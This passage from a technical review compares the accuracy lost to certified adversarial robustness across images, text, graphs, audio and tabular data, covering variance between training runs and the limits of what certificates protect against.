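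Protecting against both kinds of poisoning lowers accuracy more. Clean accuracy was about 67%, probably on PubMed, because the joint certificate normally uses 200 parts and Cora-ML has only enough labels for about 100. That would be 17 points below the unsplit GCN on PubMed, or 12 points below it if the figure is for Cora-ML. The smaller graphs can practically be split into only about ten parts, and Gosch and colleagues found hardly any usable certified accuracy on them against even one false label or edge.

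High clean accuracy also doesn't guarantee strong certificates. In a two-class version of Cora-ML, certified accuracy against label poisoning was 66.5% when the attacker could change 5% of the labels and 36.2% at 10%. LabelCert, which is exact for infinitely wide networks but can handle only very small sets of labels, reached 68.7% and 32.6%. At 10%, both accuracies are lower than that of always predicting the more common class.

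Self-training works only if neighbouring nodes tend to belong to the same class. In tests on artificial graphs, it began to help when 60% of edges connected nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70% did. Citation graphs such as Cora easily meet this condition, but in a network where fraudulent accounts mostly link to honest ones, spreading labels along edges would mislabel many accounts.

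## Are the losses systematically different from those in image classification?

The published results do not show whether certification reduces accuracy more on images or on other data. For images, the loss ranges from zero on pairs of handwritten digits to more than 30 percentage points on small photographs. For other data, it ranges from zero on citation graphs with altered words to about 50 points on one of the same graphs with noisy edges. Much of this variation comes from the method and the size of the permitted changes.

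### Reference figures for images

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a mixture of attacks and interval bounds. For each rival class, the training loss uses

(1 − α) × (lead under attack) + α × (lower limit on the lead from IBP),

where the lead is the true class's score minus the rival's. If an attack leaves a lead of 1, IBP guarantees only −3 and α is 0.1, the loss treats the lead as 0.6. A second term pulls the network's last hidden layer towards that of a teacher, which is the same network after adversarial training.

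Over six training runs in which each pixel could change by up to 2/255, clean accuracy averaged 81.59% and certified accuracy 64.43%. With a limit of 8/255, the averages were 55.18% and 35.05%.

The adversarially trained teacher for 2/255 had 88.23% clean accuracy. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so a normally trained network of the same design would probably do at least as well. If so, certified training lowers this design's clean accuracy by at least 6.6 points at 2/255 and 33 points at 8/255. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt et al., 2023) reports 94% for an unprotected ResNet-50, a larger standard network, and the losses relative to that are 12.4 and 38.8 points.

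Published accuracy figures for interval-type training are probably somewhat too high, because researchers commonly tune their settings on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on a fifth of the training images instead, every method had a worse trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, though holding those images back may also have left less data for training. They found that IBP, a method from 2018, is still among the best at 8/255 when clean accuracy has priority, so the large loss at that radius has hardly shrunk.

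At a perturbation radius of 2/255, tuning alone raised the clean accuracy of CROWN-IBP, an older method with tighter bounds, to almost 6 points above the best published result. Similar tuning might reduce some of the losses reported for text and graphs.

Lipschitz networks for images mostly certify robustness to ℓ2 changes. *LipNeXt* (2026) lists AOL, a 2022 network with 136 million parameters, at 71.6% clean accuracy and 64.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. The newer LipNeXt networks beat AOL on both figures, but AOL certifies more images at 108/255, with 49.0% certified accuracy. It is hard to define the accuracy the same model loses through certification, because the Lipschitz limit is part of the architecture. AOL's clean accuracy is 22.4 points below that of the unprotected ResNet-50.

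The strongest recent smoothing methods use a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise, to denoise each image before an ordinary classifier labels it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) starts from an ImageNet classifier with 88.6% clean accuracy. It reports that extra denoising steps lower clean accuracy by introducing randomness, and that taking five votes instead of one lowers it further but raises certified accuracy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports strong results at both small and large radii, which a single noise level for all images cannot achieve. On CIFAR-10, *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) raises certified accuracy by up to 6.4% over earlier diffusion denoising.

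These gains are relative to other smoothed classifiers, so they do not measure the loss from smoothing. Cohen and colleagues' older ImageNet model has 67% clean accuracy at σ = 0.25, which is 21.6 points below the classifier with 88.6% accuracy.

The table compares these results with some from the other data types. Losses are in percentage points and certified accuracy in per cent. A dash marks a missing figure, and ≥ marks a loss that would probably be larger with a better baseline.

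| Data and method | Classes | Permitted changes | Same-model loss | Best-model loss | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images: CIFAR-10, interval-type training (De Palma) | 10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | ≥ 6.6 | ≥ 12.4 | 64.4 |
| Images: CIFAR-10, interval-type training (De Palma) | 10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ≥ 33 | ≥ 38.8 | 35.1 |
| Images: CIFAR-10, AOL Lipschitz network | 10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | – | ≥ 22.4 | 64.0 |
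| Images: ImageNet, smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | 1,000 | ℓ2, 0.5 | – | ≥ 21.6 | 49 |
| Text: IMDB, IBP (Jia and colleagues) | 2 | synonyms for every word | 8 | ≥ 12.5 | 74.2 |
| Text: IMDB, CERT-ED (Huang and colleagues) | 2 | word edits, median radius 2 | 5.2 | ≥ 5.2 | – |
| Text: SST-2, LipsLev (Abad Rocamora and colleagues) | 2 | one character edit | 20.6 | – | 7.2 |
| Audio: Speech Commands, smoothing (Park and colleagues) | 12 | ℓ2, any radius above 0 | – | – | 92.1 |
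| Audio: VoxCeleb, smoothing (Korzh and colleagues) | 1,118 | ℓ2, up to about 0.004 | – | – | – |
| Tabular: cod-rna, trees (Andriushchenko and Hein) | 2 | ℓ∞, 0.025 | 3.5 | – | 78.7 |
| Tabular: Adult, fair encoder (Ruoss and colleagues) | 2 | sensitive categories, 0.3 standard deviations | 2.0 | – | – |
| Graph: PubMed, robust GCN (Zügner and Günnemann) | 3 | 12 words | below 1 | about 1.5 | – |
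| Graph: Cora, edge smoothing (Wang, Jia and colleagues) | 7 | 5 edges at one node | – | – | 55 |
| Graph: Cora-ML, split and vote (Gosch and colleagues) | 7 | false edges in training data | about 3 | about 9 | – |

Only three of the fourteen rows have all three figures, and those are for images and text. The last column omits results that count all certified predictions, including incorrect ones.

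### Why the rows are not comparable

No formula converts an image radius of 2/255, which is a small change in brightness, into a text radius of 2 words, which is two edits. Images and sound are a partial exception because both consist of continuous values, so Park and colleagues' decibel formula also works for images. If an image's pixels have a root mean square value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 2/255 gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 36 dB, and changing every pixel by 8/255 gives 24 dB.

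The strongest certificates in Park and colleagues' study are for changes at 66 dB, which are about 30 times smaller relative to the signal than a change of 2/255 to an image. The high certified accuracy at 66 dB is therefore not evidence that speech is easier to certify than photographs.

The number of classes also affects the comparison. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on two equally common classes but 10% on ten, so a loss of the same size removes a larger share of a two-class model's advantage over guessing. By this measure, the text model lost more than the CIFAR-10 model. IBP training on film reviews lowered accuracy by 8 points, which is 21% of the normal network's 39-point advantage over guessing. The share for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is 8%, or 15% if normal training would have reached 94%.

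Dividing certified accuracy by clean accuracy gives the share of correct predictions that have a proof. The ratio is 0.79 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 0.64 at 8/255 and 0.92 for film reviews with IBP. But a poor classifier can also have a high ratio, as SAFER did with its largest noise sets (0.96).

A certificate that covers more inputs does not necessarily give better protection. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and at 2/255 each can take up to five levels, which allows about 10²¹⁴⁷ versions of the image. The median film review has 10³¹ versions. Almost all the image versions, however, look like the same picture with faint noise.

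A more useful scale is how much the permitted changes lower an ordinary model's accuracy. On sentences from film reviews, synonyms lowered it by 15 points, and the loss from IBP training was 3.1 points. Typos lowered it by almost 70 points, and the loss from IBP training was 5.6. Gerlach and colleagues chose their radii for trees this way. No one appears to have compared images with other data at radii that lower an ordinary model's accuracy equally.

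### How much results vary between training runs

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. They tried to certify each network on the same 100 images. At a radius of 0.007, the share of images certified averaged 54.3% across the ten networks, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On a set of Mars photographs labelled for frost, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points. Choosing the best seed does not reliably solve the problem, because on the Mars data a network's results on one half of the images sometimes only weakly predicted its results on the other half.

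Le and Cao list 11 papers on certified robustness whose largest improvements range from 2.04 to 9.85 points, all reported without confidence intervals, and think such improvements are probably unconvincing. But they used standard training for their own networks and tested them at radii where a small change greatly affects the share of inputs certified. On MNIST, the average share fell from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. A random seed that makes a network slightly more or less robust can therefore change the result by tens of points.

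De Palma's networks, which were trained for certification, varied far less. The 95% confidence intervals for certified accuracy were ±0.24 points at 2/255 and ±0.50 at 8/255, and those for clean accuracy were ±0.15 and ±0.25. Le and Cao's standard deviation for clean accuracy on MNIST, 0.057 points, is artificially low because they stopped training each network once it reached 99.4%.

Results on small graphs are less stable. Scholten and colleagues report 80% ± 2% accuracy for an unprotected network on Cora-ML, over five random splits and starting points. A difference of a point or two on a small citation graph is therefore weak evidence of a loss or a gain, as is a difference of a few tenths of a point from single runs on a larger dataset. The 8-point loss on film reviews and the difference between the two CIFAR-10 radii are far too large to be due to chance.

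### One method on two kinds of data

Losses on images and other data are easier to compare when the method is the same. Andriushchenko and Hein's trees, trained for provable robustness, lost 0, 3.5 and 4.6 points of accuracy on three tabular datasets. On five pairs of image classes, the results ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 1.9, so the losses were mostly smaller on images.

An earlier method for certifying stumps, from *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), gave the opposite result. Horváth and colleagues report that, with ℓ1 limits on perturbations, its clean accuracy was 0.8 and 2.0 points below standard training on two medical tabular datasets, and 3.6 to 7.4 points below on three image tasks. Their own smoothed stumps eliminated the loss on MNIST but lost 7.8 points on pictures of shoes.

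Whether accuracy losses are larger for tables or images therefore depends on the method and the distance, which is hard to explain by a fixed property of either kind of data. However, these image tasks all have two classes and are much easier than CIFAR-10.

Scholten and colleagues found that, on both images (CIFAR-10) and a graph (Cora-ML), adding noise everywhere gave higher clean accuracy but weaker certificates than hiding whole pixels or nodes. Their method combines the two approaches by adding noise to a random selection of pixels or nodes, and it had a better trade-off between accuracy and certificate strength on both datasets.

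However, the image attacker can change three pixels by a total ℓ2 distance of 0.35, while the graph attacker can remove up to 40 words from one paper. The method selects each pixel or node for noise with probability s, so all r altered ones receive noise in a share sʳ of the copies. In the worst case, the top class loses its votes on all the other copies, so it needs more than 1.5 − sʳ of the votes to keep a majority. With two settings that worked well, s = 0.85 for images and 0.81 for the graph, this threshold is 89% for three pixels and 69% for one paper. The size of the change raises both thresholds further.

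Delattre and colleagues also kept the model constant. LLaVA-Guard repeated 89% of its unsafe labels after strong image noise, but only 32% after noise that replaced a quarter of the text tokens. This is consistent with text being more fragile, but the two noise levels are not equivalent.

### Redundant evidence

Certified robustness may reduce accuracy only slightly on long texts and connected graphs because many parts of the input indicate the same class. CERT-ED's results support this explanation. It lost 0.2 points of accuracy on spam emails, which contain many clues, and 5.2 points on film reviews of similar length.

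Horváth and colleagues' results also fit this pattern. With an ℓ1 limit of 1, an attacker can move one feature across its whole range. The smoothed stumps had certificates for 97% to 99% of their correct predictions on MNIST, where a feature is one of 784 pixels, and for 84% on the breast cancer data, where it is one of about ten measurements.

Redundancy in the input seems to reduce the loss only when the attacker can alter a limited part of that input. Neighbouring pixels in a CIFAR-10 photograph contain much of the same information, yet certification at 8/255 lowers accuracy by at least 33 points. The attacker can change every pixel at once, just as Jia and colleagues' attacker can replace every word, so no part of the input is guaranteed to stay unchanged.

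### Small architectures

Interval methods work best on small networks, which increases the accuracy lost relative to the best available model. On film reviews, smoothed RoBERTa was about 7 points more accurate than a small CNN trained with interval bound propagation (IBP).

But size explains little of the same-model loss. De Palma's teachers and students have the same architecture. At 2/255, one teacher had 88.23% clean accuracy and 73.26% under a standard set of attacks, but a verifier with up to 600 seconds per image certified only 1.2% of 500 test images. Its student had 81.55% clean accuracy, 70.71% under attack and 64.4% certified. At 8/255, the student's clean accuracy was 23 points lower than the teacher's and its accuracy under attack was 4.8 points lower, but its certified accuracy was 35.8%, compared with zero for the teacher. The architecture can therefore represent a more accurate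 classifier that also resists these attacks, but the verifier can rarely prove that classifier's robustness.

A larger network does not necessarily remove this conflict. When training used extra data, enlarging *LipNeXt*'s networks further raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy.

The losses differ between models rather than between kinds of data. Small text networks, like image networks, lose more accuracy with provable training than with adversarial training. For typos, adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Huang and colleagues' network by 0.8 points, and provable training with IBP lowered it by 5.6. Provable training instead left trees 4 points more accurate on cod-rna than adversarial training did. The bounds for trees are nearly exact, so the tightness of the bound probably matters more than the number of parameters.

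### Familiar noise

Smoothing should reduce accuracy less when the noise resembles variation that the base classifier already handles. Graph results support this. Adding noise to a paper's words slightly raised accuracy, while adding random edges lowered one network's accuracy to chance level.

Unfamiliar inputs also cause errors in image classification. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that at larger radii the diffusion model misestimates the noise and produces images unlike those the classifier was trained on. Training the classifier to handle these errors raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 89.8% to 92.0% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.25.

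Speech is harder to fit into this explanation. Mild Gaussian noise almost tripled DeepSpeech2's error rate until Olivier and Raj trained it on noisy speech, even though hiss is common in real recordings. Deleting 90% of the words in an email is unnatural, but RoBERTa classified such emails almost perfectly after training on them. Training on the noise matters more than whether the noise is natural, but it cannot help when the noise removes the information needed for the prediction.

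### Demanding perturbation sets

The accuracy loss may simply depend on how much the attacker can change. This explanation has the most direct support, because some experiments vary the permitted changes while keeping the data and model fixed. Raising the permitted perturbation from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 lowered De Palma's clean accuracy by 26 points. On Yelp reviews, raising AdaptDel's minimum deletion rate from 50% to 95%, which allows larger certificates, increased the accuracy loss from 1.4 to 20.9 points.

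Zügner and Günnemann's results on Citeseer are an exception. Changing 12 words was enough to alter their normally trained network's prediction for two-thirds of the papers, so the set of allowed changes was demanding, but robust training caused no measurable loss of accuracy. MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, is another exception. Trees lost at most 0.3 points there when every pixel could change by 0.3.

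Accuracy loss may be better predicted by whether the permitted changes can hide the differences between classes than by the type of data. Four-star and five-star reviews differ by a few words, which deletion easily removes, whereas a paper's topic can also be inferred from the papers it cites.

### What a certificate is worth

A small accuracy loss has little value if the certificate misses the attacks that matter. Cullen and colleagues argue that current certificates may offer "more security theater than actual security". A certificate can cover a wrong prediction or an input that an attacker has already altered. Certificates based on distance limits also tend to miss attacks such as rotating an image. An attacker who can see the certificates can use them to search for successful attacks more efficiently, so Cullen and colleagues want only trusted users to have access to them.

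The point about altered inputs has a partial answer. Suppose an attacker can move an input by at most 0.5, and the input that arrives has a certified radius of 0.6. The original must lie within that radius, so the model would have given it the same class. That class may still be wrong, but the model would have made the same mistake without the attack. Cullen and colleagues accept that predictions stay constant against an attacker with a known limit.

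The reply fails if the attacker can move the input by a distance of 2, and real attackers rarely face a distance limit. Someone trying to fool an image classifier has no reason to keep each pixel change within 2/255. Text certificates have the same weakness, so an attack that replaced many words could still defeat CERT-ED on many film reviews.

Some certificates for other data describe an attacker's actual options more closely. RobustRAG allows any content in a corrupted passage, and one of Chen, Wang and colleagues' certificates for PDF malware allows unlimited insertions anywhere in the file. Such certificates address part of the objection, but they can bring losses that accuracy doesn't show. The classifier with the PDF guarantee, for example, was only 0.8 points less accurate but raised 27 times as many false alarms.
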